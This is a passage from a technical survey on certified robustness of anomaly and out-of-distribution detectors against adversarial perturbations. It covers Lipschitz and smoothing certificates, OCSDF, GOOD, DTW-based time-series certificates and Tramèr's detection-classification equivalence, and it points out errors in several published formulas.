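where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. An output is largest when each input with a positive weight is as high as possible and each input with a negative weight is as low as possible. The calculation starts from $x - \epsilon$ and $x + \epsilon$, so it suits $\ell_\infty$ budgets. If the final lower bound for one label exceeds the upper bounds for all the others, no change in the box can alter the answer.

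These bounds are loose because the calculation ignores which values move together. If two units copy the same input, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the computed interval runs from $-1$ to 1. Training against the bounds tightens them but lowers accuracy. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, cite a classifier trained this way for a budget of 2/255 that labelled 71.2% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.1% for their own ordinary network.

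Randomized smoothing works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the answer stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is $0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$.

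Suppose 90% of the noisy copies get label A. Moving the input by $r$ moves the centre of the noise by $r$. A half-space loses the most noise under this shift of all regions that contain 90% of it, and its share falls from $\Phi(1.28)$ to $\Phi(1.28 - r/\sigma)$. That share reaches one half at $r = 1.28\sigma = 0.32$, so label A keeps its majority for any smaller shift.

In practice the probabilities are estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, and the number of samples limits the radius. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence we know only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. The certified radius is then at most about $2.46\sigma$, however robust the model is.

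Brau and colleagues compare how much computation the available methods need. A complete verifier always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so current verifiers mostly use simplified bounds and sometimes return "unknown". Smoothing needs many runs of the network per input, while a Lipschitz-bounded network needs one.

In the tutorial, Brau and colleagues also say they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so no single $L$ covers all inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant exists for images, but it may be too large to be useful. The lack of comparable certificates matters because some of the best results under attack come from transformers, including Swin-L on ImageNet and the PatchGuard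 detector.

### The radius of a verdict

An anomaly detector has one score and a threshold, which makes the Lipschitz certificate simpler. If the score $s$ has constant $L$, a change of size $\epsilon$ moves it by at most $L\epsilon$. The verdict therefore cannot change within a distance of less than

$$r(x) = \frac{|s(x) - t|}{L}$$

On the number line, with score $s(x) = |x|$, Lipschitz constant $L = 1$ and threshold $t = 0.95$, the anomaly at 3 has a certified radius of 2.05. A normal input at 0.2 has radius 0.75, and one at 0.94 has radius 0.01. The detector wrongly flags the normal input at 0.97 as an anomaly, and this false alarm is also certified, with radius 0.02.

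The radius depends on the threshold as much as on the network. Raising $t$ from 0.95 to 2 increases the radius for the normal input scoring 0.2 from 0.75 to 1.8 and reduces the anomaly's from 2.05 to 1. A designer could therefore report very large radii for normal inputs by setting the threshold so high that the detector misses most anomalies. Rescaling the score and threshold together doesn't change the radius, because multiplying both by 1,000 also multiplies $L$ by 1,000.

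The same argument bounds the error rates under attack. At budget $\epsilon$, the worst-case false alarm rate is at most $\Pr[s(X^+) > t - L\epsilon]$ and the worst-case rate of missed anomalies is at most $\Pr[s(X^-) \le t + L\epsilon]$. Both bounds can be estimated from the scores of an unperturbed, labelled test set. In the number-line example with a budget of 0.5, the first bound is $\Pr[|X^+| > 0.45] = 55\%$, which equals the true worst-case rate.

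### Certified AUROC

To avoid choosing a threshold, one can certify the ranking instead. No score can change by more than $L\epsilon$, so an anomaly still ranks above a normal input if its score started more than $2L\epsilon$ higher:

$$\text{AUROC}_\epsilon \ge \Pr\big[s(X^-) - s(X^+) > 2L\epsilon\big]$$

The right-hand side is the certified AUROC. It takes no more work to compute than ordinary AUROC. We subtract $2L\epsilon$ from every anomaly's score and recompute the ranking.

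Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, introduced this measure for a detector with $L = 1$. Their score $f$ runs the other way, with higher values for more normal inputs. Let $F_0$ be the cumulative distribution of $f$ on anomalies and $p_1$ its density on normal inputs. In this notation the bound becomes

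$$\Pr\big[f(X^+) - 2\epsilon > f(X^-)\big] = \int F_0(v)\, p_1(v + 2\epsilon)\, dv$$

The published formula has $p_1(v - 2\epsilon)$ instead. This moves the normal scores away from the anomalies' scores, so the guarantee would improve as the attacker's budget grew. On the number line at a budget of 1.25, the published formula gives a bound of 1, while the correct one gives 0.5, which matches the worst case worked out earlier. The certified values Béthune and colleagues report fall as the budget rises, so the mistake appears to be in the printed formula and not in their results.

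### Learning a distance with OCSDF

The detector OCSDF (One Class Signed Distance Function) is designed to output an actual distance as its score. The signed distance $S(x)$ is the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the edge of the region that normal data occupy, taken as positive inside the region and negative outside.

An input at $S = -4$ lies 4 units outside the normal region. No smaller change can bring it inside, so the certificate would be exact if the network learned $S$ perfectly.

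Training needs no real anomalies. The program draws random points from the box of all valid inputs, and in high dimensions almost none of them resemble normal data. It trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate the normal examples from these points. Then it moves new random points towards the network's current boundary and trains again. Because the score approximates a distance, the program can use its value and gradient to set how far and in which direction to move each point.

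The loss for an example with label $y$, which is $+1$ for normal data and $-1$ for generated points, is

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\, m - y f(x)\big) - y f(x)$$

The first term enforces a margin $m$ on each side. The second pushes the two groups of scores as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows, which makes the score change at the maximum rate of 1 per unit of distance. Béthune and colleagues prove that the ideal network equals the signed distance plus $m$, provided the generated points cover all of the space outside the normal region except a small gap.

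If training falls short of this ideal, detection gets worse, but the certificate remains valid because it depends only on the network being 1-Lipschitz. The table shows certified AUROC averaged over ten experiments per dataset. In each experiment, one class is normal and the other nine are anomalous.

| Euclidean budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| 8/255 | 93.2% | 53.1% |
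| 16/255 | 89.9% | 48.8% |
| 36/255 | 78.4% | 38.4% |
| 72/255 | 57.5% | 22.5% |

On unchanged digits, OCSDF performs about as well as Deep SVDD, which scored 94.8% and has no certificate. The averages combine very different results for individual digits. At 72/255, the guarantee is 96.2% when the normal digit is 1 and 14.1% when it is 2.

These budgets are small. A Euclidean change of 16/255, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, shifts each pixel by about half a grey level out of 255. For a CIFAR-10 image, the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 in the attack experiments allows Euclidean changes of up to 1.74, about six times the largest budget in the table.

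On CIFAR-10, OCSDF has a clean AUROC of only 57.4%, below Deep SVDD's 64.8%. At 16/255, its guaranteed AUROC is already below the 50% that a collapsed detector, which gives every input the same score, achieves under any attack. A user who cares only about the guarantee would therefore do better with a constant score, although OCSDF's actual AUROC under attack may be higher because the guarantee is a lower bound.

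OCSDF's AUROC barely exceeded 55% when cats were the normal class and dogs were the anomalies. Béthune and colleagues attribute such results to Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. By this measure, a scratch changed an image less than a slight brightening did. OCSDF did better on 19 tabular datasets, with an average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods.

### A Lipschitz score without a known constant

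Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, also base a robustness claim on a Lipschitz property. Their detector for tabular data, TCCM (Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching), trains a network $f$ to output the vector that leads from each normal input to the origin, which is $-x$. The network also receives a time value, fixed at 1 when the detector is in use. The score is the length of the error:

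$$s(x) = \|f(x) + x\|$$

Li and colleagues prove that if $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the score has Lipschitz constant $L + 1$. When the input moves by $\epsilon$, $f(x)$ moves by at most $L\epsilon$ and $x$ by $\epsilon$, so their sum moves by at most $(L+1)\epsilon$, and its length changes by no more than that. They call this bound a "certifiable safety margin".

The result is correct, but it gives no radius without a value for $L$. TCCM uses an ordinary ReLU network, so a finite $L$ exists, as it does for nearly every network without attention. The same proof applies to an ordinary autoencoder that scores inputs by unsquared reconstruction error. APAE is built on an autoencoder, and attacks reduced its AUROC to 9.9%. Such detectors all have a finite $L$, so this property alone does not justify calling one of them robust.

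$L$ could easily be large enough to make the radius useless. Béthune and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on five simple two-dimensional datasets and found local Lipschitz constants of at least 27 on the easiest and 1,421 on the hardest. For a score 1 unit from the threshold, substituting those values into TCCM's bound gives radii of 0.036 and 0.0007. TCCM has a different training objective and may have a smaller constant, but it would have to be calculated to know.

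The bound can also be too pessimistic. If $f(x) = -x$ everywhere, then $L = 1$ and the bound on the score's Lipschitz constant is 2, but the score is zero for every input, so its true constant is 0. This network minimises TCCM's training loss but cannot detect anomalies. Li and colleagues report evidence that training does not collapse in this way in practice. Detection is TCCM's main strength, and it had the best average rank for AUROC among 45 detectors on 47 datasets.

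The TCCM paper mentions spectral normalization, which limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector, as one way to control $L$. Building $f$ from 1-Lipschitz layers would go further and guarantee a radius of $|s(x) - t|/2$. Experiments would be needed to show whether TCCM still detects anomalies as well under that constraint, and none of the paper's four research questions concerns robustness.

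### Interval bounds around outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues certify a different score, a classifier's confidence, which is the largest of its predicted class probabilities. Low confidence marks an input as out of distribution, so an attacker hides an outlier by raising the confidence. Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), uses interval bound propagation to bound how far the confidence can rise.

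For each pair of labels $k$ and $l$, the program computes an upper bound $\bar u_{kl}$ on the difference $F_k - F_l$ over the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball around an outlier. The confidence anywhere in the ball then satisfies

$$\log \text{conf}(x') \le \max_k \; -\log \sum_l e^{-\bar u_{kl}}$$

During training, GOOD minimises a simpler version of this bound on a large, varied set of photographs, alongside the usual loss for classifying normal images. The guaranteed AUROC compares the confidence on unchanged normal images with the upper bounds for the outliers.

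The guarantee therefore covers attacks that hide anomalies, but not attacks that cause false alarms. OCSDF's certified AUROC is a harder test because it allows the attacker to change both normal and anomalous inputs.

The number after GOOD in the table is the percentage of training outliers to which the worst-case bound applies. ACET, an earlier method, trains against attacks on outliers without computing any bound. No method used the test outliers in training.

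| Normal data | Outliers | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Method | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | GOOD 100 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | ACET | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | GOOD 100 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | GOOD 100 | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
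| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD 80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD 100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |

For house numbers, the guarantee and the attack result place GOOD's worst-case AUROC between 98.1% and 98.4%, and ACET's between 0% and 99.5%. A guarantee of 0% means that the proof method failed, not that an attack succeeded.

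The attacks may overestimate robustness here. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the network's output can be completely flat around an outlier, which leaves the attack without a gradient to follow. They needed several restarts and attacks transferred from other models to avoid this problem.

Handwritten letters are hard because a budget of 0.3 can change what people see in a digit, and some letters look like digits even before any change. CIFAR-10 is hard partly because some training outliers show objects from the normal classes, so forcing low confidence around every outlier also lowers confidence on normal images. Dropping this requirement for the hardest 20% of outliers raises clean AUROC from 70.0% to 85.6% but lowers the guarantee from 54.2% to 42.3%.

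GOOD keeps its classification accuracy: GOOD 80 reaches 96.3% on house numbers and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. Certified classifiers usually lose much more accuracy, but they have to keep their labels constant around normal images, some of which lie close to a boundary between classes. GOOD only has to keep its confidence low around outliers.

### Smoothing an anomaly score

Randomized smoothing needs no special network, which makes it attractive for detectors that already exist. The obvious adaptation is to average the score over noisy copies of the input, $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[s(x + \eta)]$. If the score always lies between $a$ and $b$, moving the input by $r$ can raise this average to at most

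$$a + (b-a)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(x)-a}{b-a}\right) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The bound depends heavily on $b$, the maximum possible score, even if no one has ever observed a score that high. If the minimum possible score is 0 and an input with an average score of 1 moves by half a standard deviation, the new average is at most 2.2 when $b$ is 10, 3.4 when $b$ is 100 and 6.4 when $b$ is 10,000.

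A reconstruction error or a negative log-likelihood may have no maximum, and then there is no finite bound, because the network might give a very large score in a tiny region that the noise rarely reaches from $x$ but reaches more often from $x'$.

Percentile smoothing avoids this by replacing the average with a percentile, usually the median. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, apply the technique, which Chiang and colleagues had introduced for object detection in 2020. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value that the noisy score stays below with probability $p$. For every $x'$ within a Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$,

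$$h_{\underline p}(x) \le h_p(x') \le h_{\bar p}(x), \qquad \underline p = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big), \quad \bar p = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma\big)$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of an input's noisy scores are below the threshold. The calculation for a two-label classifier then applies, with "below" and "above" as the labels. If the input moves by at most $1.28 \times 0.5 = 0.64$, at least half the noisy scores stay below the threshold, so their median does too. The guarantee doesn't depend on how far the other 10% are above the threshold, so it doesn't require an upper bound on the score.

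Cao and colleagues confuse the average with the median in their certificate for AdvRAD, the diffusion-based detector. Their theorem assumes that the noisy score exceeds the threshold with probability at least $p > 1/2$. It concludes that the average noisy score stays above the threshold for every change smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The conclusion can fail even when the input is unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the noisy score is 1.05 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The assumption holds with $p = 0.9$, but the average score is 0.945, which is below the threshold. The theorem's counterpart for normal inputs also fails, because a few very high scores can raise the average above the threshold. Replacing the average with the median fixes both parts.

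Cao and colleagues calculated certified AUROC on four MVTec AD categories, using the average score for the predictions. The results may change little if the median is used instead and the noisy scores are tightly clustered, but the published results lack a valid proof. The table shows two of the categories.

| Category | Noise $\sigma$ | Budget 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.0625 | 100% | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
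| Grid | 0.125 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Grid | 0.25 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Bottle | 0.0625 | 99.9% | 95.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottle | 0.125 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 66.5% | 47.3% | 28.8% | 12.4% |

The sudden drops to zero probably occur because sampling limits the radius that can be certified, not because robustness is suddenly lost. With 100 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, for instance, no certified radius could exceed $1.5\sigma$, which would produce this pattern.

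More noise allows a larger radius but can hide the defect. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ barely affects detection on grid images, but it lowers AUROC for bottles to 66.5% even without an attack. Even the largest budget, a Euclidean change of 0.2, is modest for colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Spread evenly, it alters each colour value by about a ninth of a grey level. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks on AdvRAD, at 2/255, allowed Euclidean changes up to 17 times larger.

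### A certificate for stretched and delayed time series

Euclidean distance suits time series poorly because a short delay can look like a large change. The series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 contain the same spike one step apart, but their Euclidean distance is 1.41. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first aligns the two series. Each reading may match one or more readings in the other series, as long as the order stays the same:

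$$\text{DTW}(x,x') = \min_{\text{alignments}} \sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)} (x_i - x'_j)^2}$$

This distance is 0 for the two spikes. Liu and colleagues aim to prove that a detector's decision stays the same for every series within a given DTW distance of the input.

Percentile smoothing provides a Euclidean radius $r$. The proof must still show that every series close to $x$ in DTW distance is also within Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$. It uses a standard lower bound due to Keogh, based on a band around $x$. At each time step $i$, the band runs from the lowest to the highest value that $x$ takes within $w$ steps of $i$. If the alignment may shift readings by at most $w$ steps, the DTW distance between $x$ and another series $x'$ is at least the Euclidean distance from $x'$ to this band.

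Let the slack $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference between $x_i$ and any reading within $w$ steps of it, and let $R = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$. An opponent can change each reading by up to $\Delta_i$ and possibly stay inside the band, at a DTW cost that the lower bound cannot distinguish from zero. If $R \ge r$, the method therefore gives no guarantee. If $r > R$, Liu and colleagues state that the verdict is constant up to a DTW distance of

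$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M, \qquad M = \max_i \Delta_i$$

Their derivation assumes that the opponent's cheapest option is to use up the slack everywhere and put all the remaining change into a single time step. Spreading the remainder over all the steps is cheaper. Let $d_i$ be the part of the change at step $i$ that falls outside the band. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x' - x\| \le \|\Delta + d\| \le R + \|d\|$$

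If $x'$ is further than $r$ from $x$ in Euclidean distance, then $\|d\|$ exceeds $r - R$, and so does the DTW distance. The argument therefore supports a radius of only

$$e = r - R$$

The two formulas agree only when all the slack is in one time step. Otherwise the published radius is too large for the proof.

Suppose a single sensor has 50 readings, $\sigma = 0.5$, and the input's median noisy score is above the threshold. If the 10th percentile is just above the threshold, $r = 0.641$. With a slack of 0.05 at every step, $R = 0.05 \times \sqrt{50} = 0.354$. The published formula then gives a radius of 0.487, while the corrected one gives 0.287. An opponent who changes every reading by 0.091 reaches the edge of the Euclidean guarantee at a distance of only 0.287 outside the band.

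With a slack of 0.1 instead, $R$ is 0.707 and there is no guarantee. So the certificate works best for series that barely change over a few time steps, where delays matter least. For the spike that motivated using DTW, the slack is 1 at every step even with $w = 2$, so $R = 2.24$.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with three detectors, usually with $w = 4$ and 1,000 noisy copies. The table gives five of the 24 combinations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of anomalies detected. The table uses "point-adjusted" F1, which counts a whole anomalous period as detected if the detector flags any moment in it. This inflates the values.

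| Data | Detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Inputs with a certificate | Mean published radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.5% | 0.189 |
| UCR-1 | DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 74.9% | 0.351 |
| SMAP | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.1% | 0.037 |
| SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.6% | 0.013 |
| Credit card | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |

If the published radii come from the published formula, they are probably too large. The share of certified inputs does not change, because both formulas give a positive radius exactly when $r > R$.

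On the credit card data, almost every input has a certificate, but the detector is nearly useless, with an F1 of 0.003 and an AUROC of 30%. Only 0.17% of the time steps are anomalous, so a detector can give stable verdicts almost everywhere and still fail to find the fraud. Liu and colleagues also define certified F1, which addresses this problem by counting a detected anomaly only if its verdict is both correct and certified. For COUTA on SMAP with $\sigma = 1$, certified F1 was about 0.5 when the opponent could hide anomalies with a DTW budget of 0.2.

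They also attacked COUTA with a DTW budget of 1.0, well beyond its typical certified radius. On UCR-1, the attack reduced F1 from 0.682 to 0.084 without a defence. Under attack, F1 was 0.761 with an earlier smoothing defence designed for Euclidean changes and 0.948 with the new one. The DTW formula cannot explain this improvement, since it only computes a radius after detection. The improvement more likely comes from the percentile score and from a step that removes some of the added noise before scoring.

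## When robust detection and robust classification are the same problem

An anomaly detector with a fixed threshold assigns each input one of two labels, as a binary classifier does. But a classifier's adversarial risk is defined over a distribution of inputs for each label, and nobody knows the distribution of future anomalies.

### A reference distribution in place of anomalies

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, assume a reference distribution $\mu$ that the designer chooses, for example one that is uniform over all valid inputs. Let $h(x)$ be the density of the normal data relative to $\mu$, so $h(x) = 4$ means that normal data are four times as dense at $x$ as reference points are. An input is anomalous if $h(x) \le \rho$, for a level $\rho$ that the designer also chooses. With a uniform $\mu$, this is the low-density definition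 of an anomaly.

Now build a classification problem. With probability $1/(1+\rho)$, draw an input from the normal data and label it "normal". Otherwise draw one from $\mu$ and label it "anomalous". By Bayes' rule, an input $x$ has the label "normal" with probability

$$\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$, so the best possible classifier for this problem flags exactly the anomalies. If $X^\mu$ is a random reference point, the risk of a detector with score $s$ and threshold $t$ is

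$$R = \frac{1}{1+\rho}\Pr[s(X^+) > t] + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\Pr[s(X^\mu) \le t]$$

The first probability is the false alarm rate. The second is the share of reference points that the detector accepts. If $\mu$ is uniform, this share is the relative volume of the region the detector accepts. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of detectors approaches the lowest possible risk if and only if the region they accept approaches the true normal region.

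This risk is easy to estimate from held-out normal data and random draws from $\mu$, without any real anomalies. The result also justifies the older practice of training a classifier against artificial anomalies, if the artificial points come from $\mu$ and have the right weight. In a test on 16 months of one computer's outgoing network traffic, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) trained this way had a lower risk than a standard one-class version at nearly every level $\rho$. The comparison may be unfair to the one-class version, which does not use $\mu$.

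Adversarial risk carries over one term at a time:

$$R_\epsilon = \frac{1}{1+\rho}\Pr\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X^+)} s(x') > t\Big] + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\Pr\Big[\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X^\mu)} s(x') \le t\Big]$$

These are the worst-case rates of false alarms and missed anomalies, with reference points used in place of anomalies. Results about the corrupted-instance risk of two-label classifiers therefore also apply to the detector, including Pydi and Jog's lower bound when $\rho = 1$. OCSDF, which learns to separate normal data from random points, is an example of this reduction.

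The formula holds for one fixed threshold. A different threshold gives a different classifier, and AUROC, which covers all thresholds at once, is not a classification risk.

The reference distribution $\mu$ must also cover the anomalies the detector will be used on. Suppose no region is more than $c$ times as probable under the real anomalies as under $\mu$. For a given detector, the anomalies an opponent can hide form a fixed set, so the real worst-case miss rate is at most $c$ times the worst-case miss rate under $\mu$.

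This factor can be very large. If an input has ten measurements, $\mu$ is uniform, and the real anomalies are uniform over half the range of each measurement, then $c = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A detector that misses only 0.1% of reference points could then miss every real anomaly. If anomalies occur where $\mu$ has zero probability, the miss rate on reference points puts no bound on the miss rate on real anomalies.

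Ruff and colleagues describe the uniform distribution as a default for designers who know nothing about the anomalies, and note that some well-known methods implicitly assume it. Known anomalies are also an incomplete reference, because they may not represent the unknown ones.

### The reference decides which detector is robust

Suppose normal inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, the score is $|x|$, the budget is 0.5, and $\rho = 1$, so both error rates have equal weight. A loose detector has its threshold at 1.5 and a tight one at 1.

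An opponent cannot push any normal input beyond $|x| = 1.5$, so the loose detector never raises a false alarm, but the opponent can hide any anomaly with $|x| \le 2$ from it. Under attack, the tight detector raises false alarms on half of the normal inputs, but the opponent can hide only anomalies with $|x| \le 1.5$.

| Reference distribution | Adversarial risk, loose | Adversarial risk, tight |
|---|---|---|
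| Uniform, $\lvert x\rvert$ between 2 and 4 | 0% | 25% |
| Uniform, $\lvert x\rvert$ between 1.5 and 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Uniform on $[-4, 4]$ | 25% | 43.75% |

For the references in the first two rows, both detectors are perfect on unchanged inputs, so ordinary testing would not distinguish them. Their AUROC is also the same, because they use the same score. A designer who relied on the default in the last row would choose the loose detector, and an opponent could hide every anomaly between 1.5 and 2. Training on pseudo-anomalies involves the same choice, which may be part of why COBRA lost most of its robustness on industrial photographs when rotations replaced its usual distortions.

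Steinwart and colleagues also consider unlabelled data in which a share $\eta$ of the examples are anomalies. If $\mu$ is the distribution of those anomalies and $\rho = 2\eta$, the best detector is also the best classifier for the hidden labels. But the user has to guess both $\mu$ and $\rho$, and cannot confirm the guess from the data alone.

### Rejecting instead of answering

Another line of research uses the word "detector" for a classifier that can refuse to answer. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, compares such detectors with ordinary classifiers. The detector $g$ outputs either a label or the rejection symbol $\bot$. It fails on an input $x$ with label $y$ if

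$$g(x) \ne y \quad \text{or} \quad g(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x' \in B_\epsilon(x)$$

The detector must label the unchanged input correctly, so it cannot reject everything. On a changed input, it may give the right label or reject. Its robust risk is the probability of failure on a random input.

Tramèr proves that a detector with robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$ yields a classifier with adversarial risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier works as follows on an input $x'$:

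1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector succeeds on $x$, and an opponent moves $x$ to some $x'$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $x'$, its label is $y$. If it rejects $x'$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the detector accepts it. Whatever input $z$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

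$$d(x,z) \le d(x,x') + d(x',z) \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector accepts $z$, and $z$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so its label must be $y$. The classifier is therefore right wherever the detector succeeds.

In the other direction, a classifier $f$ with adversarial risk $\beta$ at radius $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector with robust risk at most $\beta$ at radius $\epsilon$. The detector outputs $f(x')$ if $f$ gives the same label everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$, and rejects $x'$ otherwise.

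Suppose $f$ is robust at $x$ and the opponent moves $x$ to $x'$, a distance of at most $\epsilon$. The midpoint between $x$ and $x'$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. Since $f$ is robust at $x$, the midpoint has label $y$. If the detector accepts $x'$, then $x'$ has the same label as the midpoint, $y$.

Tramèr states this second theorem for every metric, but the proof needs a midpoint between two inputs. Such a midpoint always exists under Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ distance, but not always under Hamming distance. If the budget is one bit flip, half the budget allows no flips, so the classifier's robustness guarantees only its ordinary accuracy.

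The factor of two also appears in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

### What the conversions cost

Both constructions require searching a ball of inputs, which is intractable for a neural network. But they need no extra training data because they use the original model unchanged.

Only the first construction preserves accuracy on unchanged inputs. The second rejects every unchanged input at which $f$ is not robust, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A detector built from the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench would keep that model's robust accuracy when the budget doubles to 16/255, but its accuracy on unchanged images would drop from 93.7% to at most 73.7%.

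A practical version of the second construction uses a certified classifier and accepts an input only if its certified radius is at least $\epsilon/2$. This rejects more inputs than necessary, because certification can fail even where the classifier is robust.

Limits on robust classifiers that hold regardless of computing power imply similar limits on robust detectors. If every accurate classifier has adversarial risk of at least $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$, every accurate detector has robust risk of at least $\beta$ at $2\epsilon$. The paper prints $\epsilon/2$ instead of $2\epsilon$, but $\epsilon/2$ does not follow from the theorem.

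The theorems would matter less if unlimited computation made robust classification easy, because an impressive detector would then imply nothing surprising. Tramèr doubts that it would, because robust accuracy is higher on training images than on new ones, which suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of data.

More recently, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) showed that computation can matter by constructing tasks in which a defence that does extra computation after it receives an input is stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the tasks are generative, meaning that an input can have many valid answers, so the result doesn't settle whether computation matters for image classifiers.

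*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, identifying adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's outputs.

### Testing published claims

Tramèr uses the first theorem to check whether published results are plausible. If a detector's claimed accuracy at $\epsilon$ is far above the best known classifier's accuracy at $\epsilon/2$, either the claim is wrong or the detector's designers have made a major advance in classification without reporting it.

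Some papers report a false alarm rate and a missed-attack rate instead of robust accuracy. Tramèr converts these to a lower bound on robust accuracy by adding them to the classifier's ordinary error rate and subtracting the total from 100%. For instance, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. Many anomaly detection papers report only an AUROC, which gives no useful bound, so this check can't be applied to them.

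The claims made for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a better classifier than any then known. The table includes claims by Miller, Lee, Raghuram, Roth and their colleagues. The last column gives the best classifier's robust accuracy at half the budget.

| Data | Detector | Budget | Claimed, with rejection | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues, 2019 | 2.9 ($\ell_2$) | 75% | 30% |
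| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues, 2018 | 20/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 81% | 59% |
| MNIST | Raghuram and colleagues, 2021 | 8.9 ($\ell_2$) | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues, 2019 | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 66% | 79% |

The MNIST budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an opponent could turn one into the other. Three of the 12 claims are less implausible, since they exceed the best classifier by seven percentage points or less. But the claim of Lee and colleagues still looks implausible in 2026, because it implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the top classifier on RobustBench has 73.7% at the smaller budget of 8/255.

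Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Later attacks designed for the detectors broke many of them.

Certified results fit the theory much better. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

### Why rejection is different from an anomaly alarm

Under Tramèr's definition, a classifier succeeds when it rejects a slightly changed picture of a cat, because it avoids a wrong label, whereas an anomaly detector that flags a slightly changed picture of a normal product raises a false alarm. The definition also doesn't cover true anomalies, because it assumes that every input has one of the known labels. So with a single normal class, a model that labels every input normal has a robust risk of zero.

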